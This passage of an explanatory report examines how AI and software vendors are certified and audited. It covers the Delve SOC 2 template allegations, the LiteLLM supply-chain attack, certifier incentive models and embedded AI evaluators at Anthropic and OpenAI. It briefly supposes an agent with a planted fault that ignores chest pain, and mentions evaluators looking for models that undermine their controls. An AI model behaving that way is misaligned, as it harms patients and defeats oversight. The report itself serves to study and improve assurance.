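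The researchers also checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using 17 tests gentle enough not to disrupt the businesses. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm this. Some banks may not have read the scan reports.

The 86 per cent should also be read with care, because it includes flaws that were not rated as high severity. By far the most common flaw that should have prevented certification, found on 63 per cent of the sites, was a missing check that software loaded from other websites hadn't been altered. The researchers rated this as medium severity. Their counts for all the flaws they rated as high add up to 334, so at most 334 sites, or 28 per cent, were found to have one. However, the gentle tests couldn't look for SQL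 injection, so more sites may have had serious flaws. The results suggest that serious, visible flaws were common on sites that should have passed a scan, but that most of the sites didn't have one.

### What has changed since

The council told the researchers that it had passed their paper to the companies that run its approval tests for scanners. It also said that it kept changing those tests so that vendors couldn't tune their scanners to them, and that it warned or removed vendors after complaints from customers. The researchers published their shop's code, which is useful for improving scanners but means that a scanner could now do well on that shop because it was tuned to it. The 2019 results are therefore a poor guide to how good any scanner is today.

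The standard has changed more visibly. Version 3.2.1 expired in March 2024, and companies now validate against version 4.0.1, as SAP (2026) did for a payments product in March 2026. The new version requires merchants to list and authorise the scripts (small programs) that run on their payment pages. This addresses the most common flaw in the survey. Verizon also sees more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose, but in 2024 it thought it was too early to tell whether results would improve.

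### What carries over to AI vendors

The experiment would work for AI. Researchers could build an agent with known faults, for example one that ignores chest pain whenever the patient also asks about an appointment, and see who certifies it. This would cost far more than a few scans, since AIUC-1 certification takes weeks, and a certifier would probably notice that the vendor had no customers. But it would show whether quarterly tests find this kind of fault, which reading about the test method can't show.

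The problem of scope also applies to AI agents. At Heartland and Target, intruders started in a part of the network that seemed to have little to do with card payments. An attack on the hospital group's agent might start in the appointment calendar or in a letter that a patient attaches to a message.

AI vendors mostly lack the pressure that backs the card standard. An acquiring bank can close a merchant's account, and the networks can fine companies or make them compensate the issuing banks. An AI vendor can choose between SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, or get none of them, and usually risks nothing worse than losing a customer. Assessors passed CardSystems and Heartland despite the pressure on card companies, so it would be optimistic to expect more from voluntary certificates.

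Card networks can also find out when an assessor was wrong. MasterCard and a few banks noticed a small pattern of fraud, traced it first to Merrick and then to CardSystems, and asked questions that led to the discovery of the breach. They could do this because a stolen card number eventually leads to a purchase that somebody disputes. If the hospital group's agent offers a later appointment to a patient with a tight chest, she may never learn that it should have alerted a nurse. Nobody is comparing her case with those at the vendor's other customers, either.

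## The Delve allegations and the LiteLLM breach

Customers rarely compare audit reports, because non-disclosure agreements usually let each customer see only its own vendors' reports. In December 2025, a leak made it possible to compare nearly 500 SOC 2 reports. They belonged to clients of Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

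Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Software like Delve's gathers evidence for an auditor, such as staff lists, policies and records of security settings. The hospital group's vendor, with its sixty employees, might well use it. That is fine as long as the auditor still tests the controls and reaches the conclusions.

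### The accusation

In late December someone anonymously emailed several hundred of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their reports was open to anyone online and that Delve had written the reports itself. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later but told clients that their reports were still valid, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

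Someone who worked for one of those clients then investigated with people from other client companies and published the results under a pseudonym on 19 March 2026. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of supplying made-up evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions, and accuses audit firms of signing those conclusions without real checks.

Part of the accusation is first-hand. Staff at DeepDelver's company accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never took place, ten ready-made business risks, and some security policies they knew were inaccurate. The auditor's tests then recorded regular board meetings and daily backups, with no exceptions, although the company had neither. All this took about four hours, plus two hours per employee. Doing the work properly later took the company more than 200 hours.

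DeepDelver is not a neutral witness. It lost sales when customers asked questions it couldn't answer honestly, and by its own account it gave other customers false answers and kept quiet about them. The leaked files are better evidence because they don't depend on one unhappy client's memory.

### What the leaked reports contain

The leak had 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. Clients are supposed to describe their own systems, but DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 descriptions. A sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The wording also changed in batches. For example, one sentence was missing its opening "The" until early August 2025, and all the reports after that included it.

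Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and their results before the client had filled in the description of its system. A few rows of the spreadsheet held only random typing such as "sdf", and these also led to reports with an auditor's opinion. One report had the cover of one audit firm and the licence number of another.

The 259 Type 2 reports all gave the same results. In each one, the auditor reported being unable to test four controls because nothing had happened that would put them to use. Supposedly, none of the companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a customer who left. The fourth control was cyber insurance. An accountant can check that by asking for the policy, but the reports said it couldn't be tested because there had been no cyber incidents.

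Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99^259, or about 7 per cent, assuming the companies were independent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about two in a million. A template with the answer already filled in is a much simpler explanation.

### Delve's answer

Delve rejected the accusation the next day. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company doesn't issue reports. It said that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that clients can use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve attributed the shared wording to fixed lists of controls and to templates the auditors provide. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that clients were responsible for correcting.

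This explains some of the similarities. If hundreds of small software companies adopt the same list of controls, their reports will list the same controls, and an audit firm may reasonably describe its standard tests in standard words. But it doesn't explain why the results were the same, because facts such as whether a customer left during the summer are specific to each company and can't come from a template.

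Who wrote the template also matters less than Delve suggests. If the auditors wrote it with the results already filled in, they would be more to blame and Delve less, but a customer reading the report would be no better off.

The order of events is another weak point. Delve says that clients receive a draft report to edit, and that "next" the auditors independently test the controls. A draft at that stage would normally contain the client's description and controls but no test results, yet the leaked drafts included test results.

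Delve has since confirmed that the spreadsheet is genuine. Kaushik calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet" in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and says that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole data. He had earlier emailed clients that human error made the document public. Both explanations could be true, and neither affects what the files contain. DeepDelver put copies online, so others can repeat the counts.

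The auditors' conduct after they received the drafts is harder to establish. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports, showed examples from two companies, and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. That alone isn't proof, since an auditor who tested everything and found the draft correct would also have left it unchanged. The false statements about board meetings and backups are more damaging because a real test should have caught them, but the public has only DeepDelver's word for those. The evidence that somebody wrote results in advance is therefore stronger than the evidence that auditors generally signed without checking, though the identical results make it hard to see what checks they could have done.

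### What followed for Delve and its clients

In early April Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He still called the accusations a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Delve nevertheless removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation involving auditors' work and promised clients direct contact with their auditors. The Tech reported that Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, and that Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, described this as "parting ways".

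Delve also offered all active clients a free second audit and a free penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. This offer is probably the most useful result for deployers, who can ask any vendor that got its SOC 2 report through Delve whether it accepted, who did the new audit and what the auditor found. A second audit by a firm from Delve's own network would be less reassuring than one by a firm the vendor found itself.

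### The attack on LiteLLM

Five days after DeepDelver published, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program for connecting to language models. It can reach hundreds of models, and developers or their automated systems had downloaded it 95 million times in the previous month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). A lawsuit claims that Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, had displayed a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate obtained through Delve.

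LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company used Trivy, a program that scans software for security weaknesses, when preparing new versions of its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes this is how they got the credentials for its account on PyPI, the public library from which developers download Python software. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted the irony that the attackers probably got in through a security tool.

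On 24 March the attackers used the account to upload two altered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. The added code searched each computer it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026), which warned British health organisations about the attack, says they were available for about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38.

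Whether a company was affected depended partly on how its developers had set up their systems to install software. Developers can tell their systems to install one exact version of a program, which they call pinning, or to fetch the newest. Companies that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe, as were users of its hosted service and of its official ready-to-run package, which pins the programs it depends on. But a company that had never heard of LiteLLM could still be affected if another program it used, such as a tool for building AI agents, automatically fetched the newest version of LiteLLM.

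LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and stopped all releases until it had reviewed its process. On 30 March it released a clean version through a new process that separates the steps of a release more strictly.

### Mercor and the lawsuits

Mercor is a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor's spokesperson didn't immediately answer questions about that claim.

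Contractors soon sued. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions by 22 April. Mercor allegedly exposed data including recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit, filed in California, alleges that Mercor itself lacked multifactor authentication and encryption, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). If that is true, some of the harm came from gaps in Mercor's own security and was unrelated to anyone's certificates.

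Another suit, in a federal court in Texas, names Delve and Berrie AI as defendants alongside Mercor. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated certifications from about 2023, and that Mercor relied on the ones LiteLLM displayed. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that their complaint refers to at least 494 fabricated reports, the same number of SOC 2 reports that DeepDelver counted. The complaint therefore seems to repeat DeepDelver's evidence and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The allegations are also unproven.

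### Who relied on whom

Software and certificates passed between these companies separately, and the evidence about the software is much better.

| Who relied on someone else | For what | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on Trivy | Scanning its software for weaknesses | LiteLLM's own account |
| Mercor on LiteLLM | Software | Mercor's statement about the attack |
| LiteLLM on Delve and an audit firm | A SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate | The Texas lawsuit |
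| Mercor on LiteLLM's certificates | Confidence in LiteLLM's security | The Texas lawsuit |
| Contractors on Mercor | Protection of their personal details | Several lawsuits |

Mercor wasn't a Delve client, and its only known connection to Delve is through LiteLLM. The claim that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates is the weakest part of that connection. A developer can install LiteLLM for free with one command, without signing a contract or asking for any documents. Some companies surely looked at the certificates first, but most of the 95 million downloads may well have happened without anyone checking them.

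If the hospital group's vendor used LiteLLM to connect its agent to the language model, the attackers could have stolen the vendor's credentials for accessing patients' messages, even though nobody at the hospital group had chosen LiteLLM.

### Whether the breach shows that the certificates were false

The attack is weak evidence that LiteLLM's certificates were worthless, even though it came in the same week as the accusation against Delve.

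An honest and careful accountant could have examined LiteLLM and still not prevented the breach. The attackers bypassed the release process on a single morning, after any such examination had ended, so every release the accountant sampled could have been properly approved.

A demanding accountant might have done better. One of the SOC 2 criteria covers risks from suppliers and others cover access, so the accountant could have asked whether a scanning tool needed to run where it could reach the credentials for publishing new versions. LiteLLM's later changes suggest that there was a weakness to find. But the criteria don't require accountants to ask that question, and many sound reports would not include the answer.

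The attack is only weak evidence that LiteLLM's SOC 2 report was false. As an invented example, suppose the same attack could have succeeded against 20 out of 100 companies with a sound report and 25 out of 100 with a false one. Someone who had thought LiteLLM's report equally likely to be sound or false should then raise the chance that it was false from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent (25 out of 45). The leaked reports are much stronger grounds for doubt, but they concern Delve's clients in general. Checking LiteLLM's report would require comparing it with what its auditor did.

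### A false report, the wrong report and an unread report

The two cases involve three different failures, which need different remedies.

If DeepDelver is right, hundreds of Delve's clients had false reports, which recorded tests that nobody did. A customer with only one report would have struggled to notice, because the sentences that revealed the template looked ordinary unless the reader saw them repeated 493 times. Each Type 2 report did contain a few clues, such as a conclusion about cyber insurance that didn't mention insurance. A suspicious customer can ask the auditor directly what it sampled and when. More certificates from the same vendor are less useful if the same firms produced them all.

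A report can also be entirely true but cover something other than what the customer uses. SOC 2 reports are about services. If LiteLLM's covered its hosted service, it could have been accurate and still of little use to a developer who downloaded the free program. The attack didn't affect the hosted service. Amazon's reports were of similarly little use to Capital One. A stricter auditor wouldn't have helped in that case. The customer has to compare the system description with the product it is buying and find other evidence for whatever the description leaves out.

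Lastly, an accurate report on the right product makes no difference if nobody reads it. A compliance officer who files the report after checking only that it exists will miss an exception listed on page 61, so listing it does nothing to protect patients.

DeepDelver's experience suggests that this is common. Quite a few large customers, DeepDelver says, never looked at the company's report or its public security page. They "just tick some internal box and move on". In the Type 2 reports from Delve's usual audit firm, the managers state that the report covers all five SOC 2 categories, but the tests cover only security. These customers missed the mismatch, which anyone could have seen without technical knowledge by comparing the two parts.

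Other customers were stricter. They sent questionnaires, and some asked for the results of a penetration test that the company had claimed but never done. The company couldn't produce them and lost several of those sales. These customers could check the company's claim by asking for the results, without seeing the leaked files or knowing whether the auditor was honest.

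## Who pays assurance providers and who checks them

The vendor chose the accounting firm that signed its SOC 2 report, agreed the fee, and can hire a different firm next year. The hospital group relies on the report but has no say in these decisions.

Suppose the vendor needs the report quickly to close the sale. One accounting firm quotes $40,000 and ten weeks, and another quotes $12,000 and ten days. The second firm may be more efficient, or it may check less. The vendor has little reason to find out which, because it can advertise "SOC 2" on its website either way. Standards can fall without anyone lying, as the careful firm loses a few clients and its partners start to wonder whether they need to check so many records. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the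 credibility of SOC reports.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even a certifier that never lies may choose to tell buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single certifier that sees every product's quality perfectly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and sellers decide whether to pay.

For example, suppose many sellers have products whose value to a buyer is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Each seller knows what its product is worth, but buyers can't tell.

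If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, only sellers with good products will pay. At a fee of $25, sellers with products worth more than $50 buy a certificate. The rest don't, and buyers value their products at $25, the average for that group. A seller whose product is worth exactly $50 is indifferent, since it ends up with $25 either way. Half the sellers pay $25, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market, and no other fee would earn it more under this rule.

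Now suppose the certifier publishes only that a seller paid for a certificate. If every seller buys one, buyers will pay $50 for a certified product, which is the average value. They will offer $0 for an uncertified product because they will assume its seller has something to hide. Every seller, including the one whose product is worthless, is then willing to pay up to $50 for the certificate. Buyers learn nothing about the products, and the certifier earns about $50 per seller, four times as much as before.

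If some products do more harm than good, Lizzeri's certifier rejects them but doesn't distinguish between the others. This resembles a pass-or-fail certificate with a low passing standard. The theory fits an ISO 42001 certificate better than it fits a SOC 2 report, which lists the tests and exceptions.

Competition can solve the problem in this model. A seller with a better-than-average product would move to a rival certifier that publishes more, and this can continue until certifiers reveal everything. But this works only if certifiers are honest and buyers understand what each certificate means.

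### Shopping for a good result

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the agencies that rate bonds. When a company that wants to sell bonds asks for a rating, the agency assesses the risk and offers either an honest rating or a higher one than the risk justifies. The company then decides whether to buy the rating, and some investors take whatever the agency publishes at face value.

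With a second agency in the market, the company can ask both for a rating and publish the one it prefers. Competition can therefore make investors worse off, the reverse of Lizzeri's result. Agencies in the model are also more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting and when a failure that would damage the agency's reputation is less likely. Both conditions tend to occur in a boom, and the market for AI agents is probably in one.

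Shopping around for an examiner can get a vendor an undeserved pass even if every examiner is honest. Suppose a vendor deserves to fail, but each examiner has a 20 per cent chance of missing the problem. If three examiners assess the vendor independently and it shows customers only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

A vendor that hires an accountant has less freedom than the bond issuer in the model, since it normally agrees to pay before anyone knows the result. But it can still abandon an examination that is going badly, or change firms after a qualified opinion, and a new customer may never hear about it. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro favour payment in advance for ratings, combined with compulsory publication of every rating. Compulsory publication would matter for SOC 2 as well. A customer can approximate it by asking the vendor whether it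 has changed auditors or stopped an examination in the last few years.

### When reputation is enough

The main argument for letting vendors pay is that part of what an assurance provider sells is its reputation. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one.

Suppose a firm makes a profit of *F* by giving an undeserved clean opinion. With probability *p*, someone finds out and the firm loses future profits worth *L*. Looking only at money, the firm does better by refusing if *pL* is greater than *F*. If *F* is $15,000 and *L* is $3 million, the two sides are equal when the chance of discovery is 0.5 per cent. For a firm founded last year, with $50,000 of future profits at stake, the chance would have to be 30 per cent. So it is reasonable to trust an established firm somewhat more, though it can still be bad at testing AI.

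The chance of discovery depends on how visible the failures are and whether anyone can trace them to the examiner. Banks traced card fraud to CardSystems, and Visa then suspended CardSystems' assessor, but when an AI agent misses a symptom, there is no such trail to follow. How much the examiner loses also depends on whether customers notice who signed the report. Customers who file reports unread are like the trusting investors in the ratings model, who take ratings at face value.

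A further condition is that the people who make the decision must suffer from the lost reputation. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000. Approving the accounts was a terrible risk for the firm as a whole, which soon gave up auditing listed companies. But refusing may have looked like the bigger risk to partners whose own income and standing depended on keeping Enron happy.

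### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from Gujarat, in western India. A court order there required certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants and left about half of them under the old system. For the other half, they changed several things at once:

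- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system, which let them check the auditors' reports. Auditors there tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent.

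Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Having better auditors doesn't fully explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Plants also responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ from one another). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the heaviest polluters.

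Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of firms that happen to have strict or lenient auditors. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, though, and central payment without repeat measurements might have done much less.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same researchers report that a few auditors under the old system did good work, and that plants which used the better auditors received fewer costly penalties. The better auditors also seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. A good reputation apparently had some value even in a market this corrupt, probably because the regulator paid attention to it.

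### What would transfer to AI

Assessments of AI vendors lack several features of the pollution checks in Gujarat. Pollution has a legal limit and an accepted way to measure it, so two engineers who visit the same chimney should get similar numbers. AI evaluators, however, could reasonably disagree about whether an agent's reply to a vague message was acceptable, and the vendor might have updated the model between their visits.

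The regulator in Gujarat could also shut a plant down. Plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on the new reports. Nobody has comparable power over most AI vendors, so more honest reports would help only if customers read them and switched vendors.

Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Any competent engineer can measure soot, but few people can tell whether an AI agent used by nurses is safe, and some of them will already work for the vendor or a competitor. Someone would also have to run the central pool and make vendors pay into it.

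The repeated checks seem the easiest part to copy, because rerunning a software test is cheap compared with sending engineers up a chimney. An independent group could rerun a random tenth of a certifier's tests on the same version of the agent and publish how often the results differed. Researchers did something similar, without waiting for permission, when they built a faulty online shop and submitted it to card-security scanners.

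### Accreditation

To be accredited for ISO 42001, a certifier must satisfy a body such as UKAS, whose assessors inspect its records, examine its staff's qualifications and watch some of its audits. The body can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the certifier's work is poor.

Certifiers pay the accreditation bodies that check them, which creates the same basic conflict of interest as vendors paying certifiers. The conflict is milder in the European Union, where each country has a single national accreditation body that may not make a profit or compete with others, so a certifier can't easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

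Watching an audit also has a weakness, because everyone involved knows the assessor is there and the auditor may be more careful than usual. The technical staff in Gujarat came after the auditor had taken his readings, when it was too late for him to take more care.

AIUC-1 has no outside accreditation of this kind. *What to Make of AIUC-1* points out that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. Its partnership with the AICPA may lend it some credibility, but the AICPA shares in the product, so it is not in the same position as a body whose job is to find fault with it.

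### Peer review of accountants

An American accounting firm that issues SOC 2 reports must normally have another accounting firm review a sample of its work every three years. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, which again is less than ideal, though the AICPA's Peer Review Board oversees the peer review programme.

This system was poorly suited to finding template reports like those in the leaked Delve files, because a reviewer who opened only one file had nothing to compare it with.

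*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes new guidance that the AICPA sent reviewers in May 2026. The AICPA tells them that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. They should also find out how the firm under review uses compliance software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the timelines look implausible or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select several examinations, often about five, by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with those from earlier years.

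A firm that gives every client the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests breaks professional standards. A reviewer would likely mark this work "nonconforming", which makes the firm more likely to get a bad review. The firm might then have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work.

Five files are a large improvement on one, but how much they catch depends on how common the copying is. Suppose a firm copied half of its reports from one template and the reviewer picks five at random from a long list. To notice the template, the reviewer needs at least two of the copies. The chance of that is

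1 − 0.5⁵ − 5 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.81

If the firm copied only a fifth of its reports, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. A firm that relies on templates for everything is therefore easy to catch, while one that cuts corners only for its cheapest clients could well pass. (With one file the chance is zero in both cases.)

The AICPA also planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients from June 2026 and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases, a specialist rechecks an examination that the reviewer has already judged, to see whether the reviewer got it right. The Journal of Accountancy says that this "enhanced oversight" has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but the article was written by the person who runs the technical side of peer review at the AICPA, who is not a neutral judge. The idea is sound and is the closest thing in American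 accounting to the repeated measurements in Gujarat. It is less clear how the AICPA will manage these checks as the volume of SOC 2 work grows.

### Private equity and accounting firms

Ownership can also affect an accountant's independence. Private-equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have invested heavily in accounting firms. American states generally require accountants to own most of any firm that signs audit opinions, so investors usually split the business in two. The accountants keep the audit firm, which signs the opinions, and the fund buys into a second company that does the tax and consulting work and often supplies the audit firm with staff and offices.

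For a SOC 2 report, one worry is that the same fund could own a stake in the vendor. The accountants who sign the opinion might then depend for staff on a company whose owner profits when the vendor does well. Another worry is that a fund that plans to sell in five years may care more about doing many quick examinations than about having a good reputation in fifteen years, and so give less weight to *L* in the earlier formula.

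In August 2026, Cohn (2026) reported in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that the AICPA was still reviewing the effects of private equity and technology and considering how to respond. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, thought the AICPA should hear more from technology companies. She now works for one, but her point is fair because software gathers so much of the evidence. A compliance officer can ask an audit firm who owns it, since the name on the opinion may not reveal it.

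### AIUC as author, tester, certifier and insurance seller

AIUC combines more roles than an accounting firm. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests AI agents against it, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. For example, a demanding standard might put off customers, and if an agent failed its test, AIUC could not issue a certificate and might lose an insurance sale. *What to Make of AIUC-1* compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

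AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies a dangerous agent that then causes damage, AIUC loses money. This reply is worth taking seriously because rating agencies and accountants don't normally have that kind of stake in the result.

The value of AIUC's insurance depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports indicating that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, and a licensed partner, such as Beazley, issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are. Mindgard sells security tests for AI, so it has its own interest in this market.

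Suppose, as an invented example, that a vendor pays a $100,000 premium, and AIUC keeps $15,000 as commission and gets another $5,000 if losses stay low. If the vendor's AI agent then causes $2 million of insured damage, the insurer pays the $2 million, while AIUC loses the $5,000 and perhaps some of the insurer's goodwill. Under any such arrangement, AIUC's direct loss is a small part of the total. The larger threat to AIUC is that the insurer stops working with it after several bad years. That could be a powerful incentive, but it works slowly and only if the insurer watches closely.

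Insurance also penalizes AIUC only for harm that leads to a claim. A wrong refund shows up in somebody's accounts within weeks, but an agent's failure to send an alert may never lead to a claim, in which case it doesn't reduce anyone's commission.

AIUC also has financial ties to a model developer. Mindgard reports that Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, took part in AIUC's first $15 million funding round. A buyer could reasonably want to know about the investment, because AIUC relies on model developers' own results for weapons risks. The investment isn't evidence that AIUC is lenient with agents built on Anthropic's models, and a small investor may have no influence.

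AIUC could reduce these conflicts without giving up the insurance business. It could let an outside body accredit its auditors and publish how many agents fail their first tests and how many never pass. It could also let the insurer commission some of the tests directly, since the insurer has the most to lose and the least reason to please the vendor.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For the companies that build the underlying models, the conflict is as much about access as money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.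 The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival, and discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work.

Companies' worry about protecting confidential information is legitimate, but a source told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can overlap with the information that shows how risky a model is. The companies also choose who evaluates them.

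The agreements that followed differ a lot. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives many of the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about what Transluce can and can't do at OpenAI.

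| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; METR accepts access and free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
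| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Openness about limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether they were justified | Transluce may say what access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

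Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The AI commentator Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's programme falls short of the promise, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

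Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI and will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, including results on the internal models that the public can't see. This oversight is quite valuable if the committee is prepared to act.

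Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the pilot's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it, such as that a monitoring system was off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

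Unlike the others, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be excellent, but an outsider shouldn't consider it as independent a check as Transluce's.

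### How much the redactions hide

In November 2026, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in the narrow categories it announced in October. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

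METR could at least disclose that some evidence was redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. This is better than omitting the evidence without saying so, but readers still can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially useful.

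Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found that none of the companies had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subjects differ, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, deeper access probably leads to more redactions, because an evaluator who sees more secrets will want to base conclusions on some of them.

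### Unpaid and paid evaluators

METR takes no money for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs access from the companies to do its most valuable work, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A company could also end the arrangement more easily than a plant in Gujarat could avoid its audit.

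Free assurance work is also hard to expand. A nonprofit can put six people in one company, but donors are unlikely to pay for a similar team at every vendor that sells agents to hospitals.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to look for weaknesses, assess how they behave and test their safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

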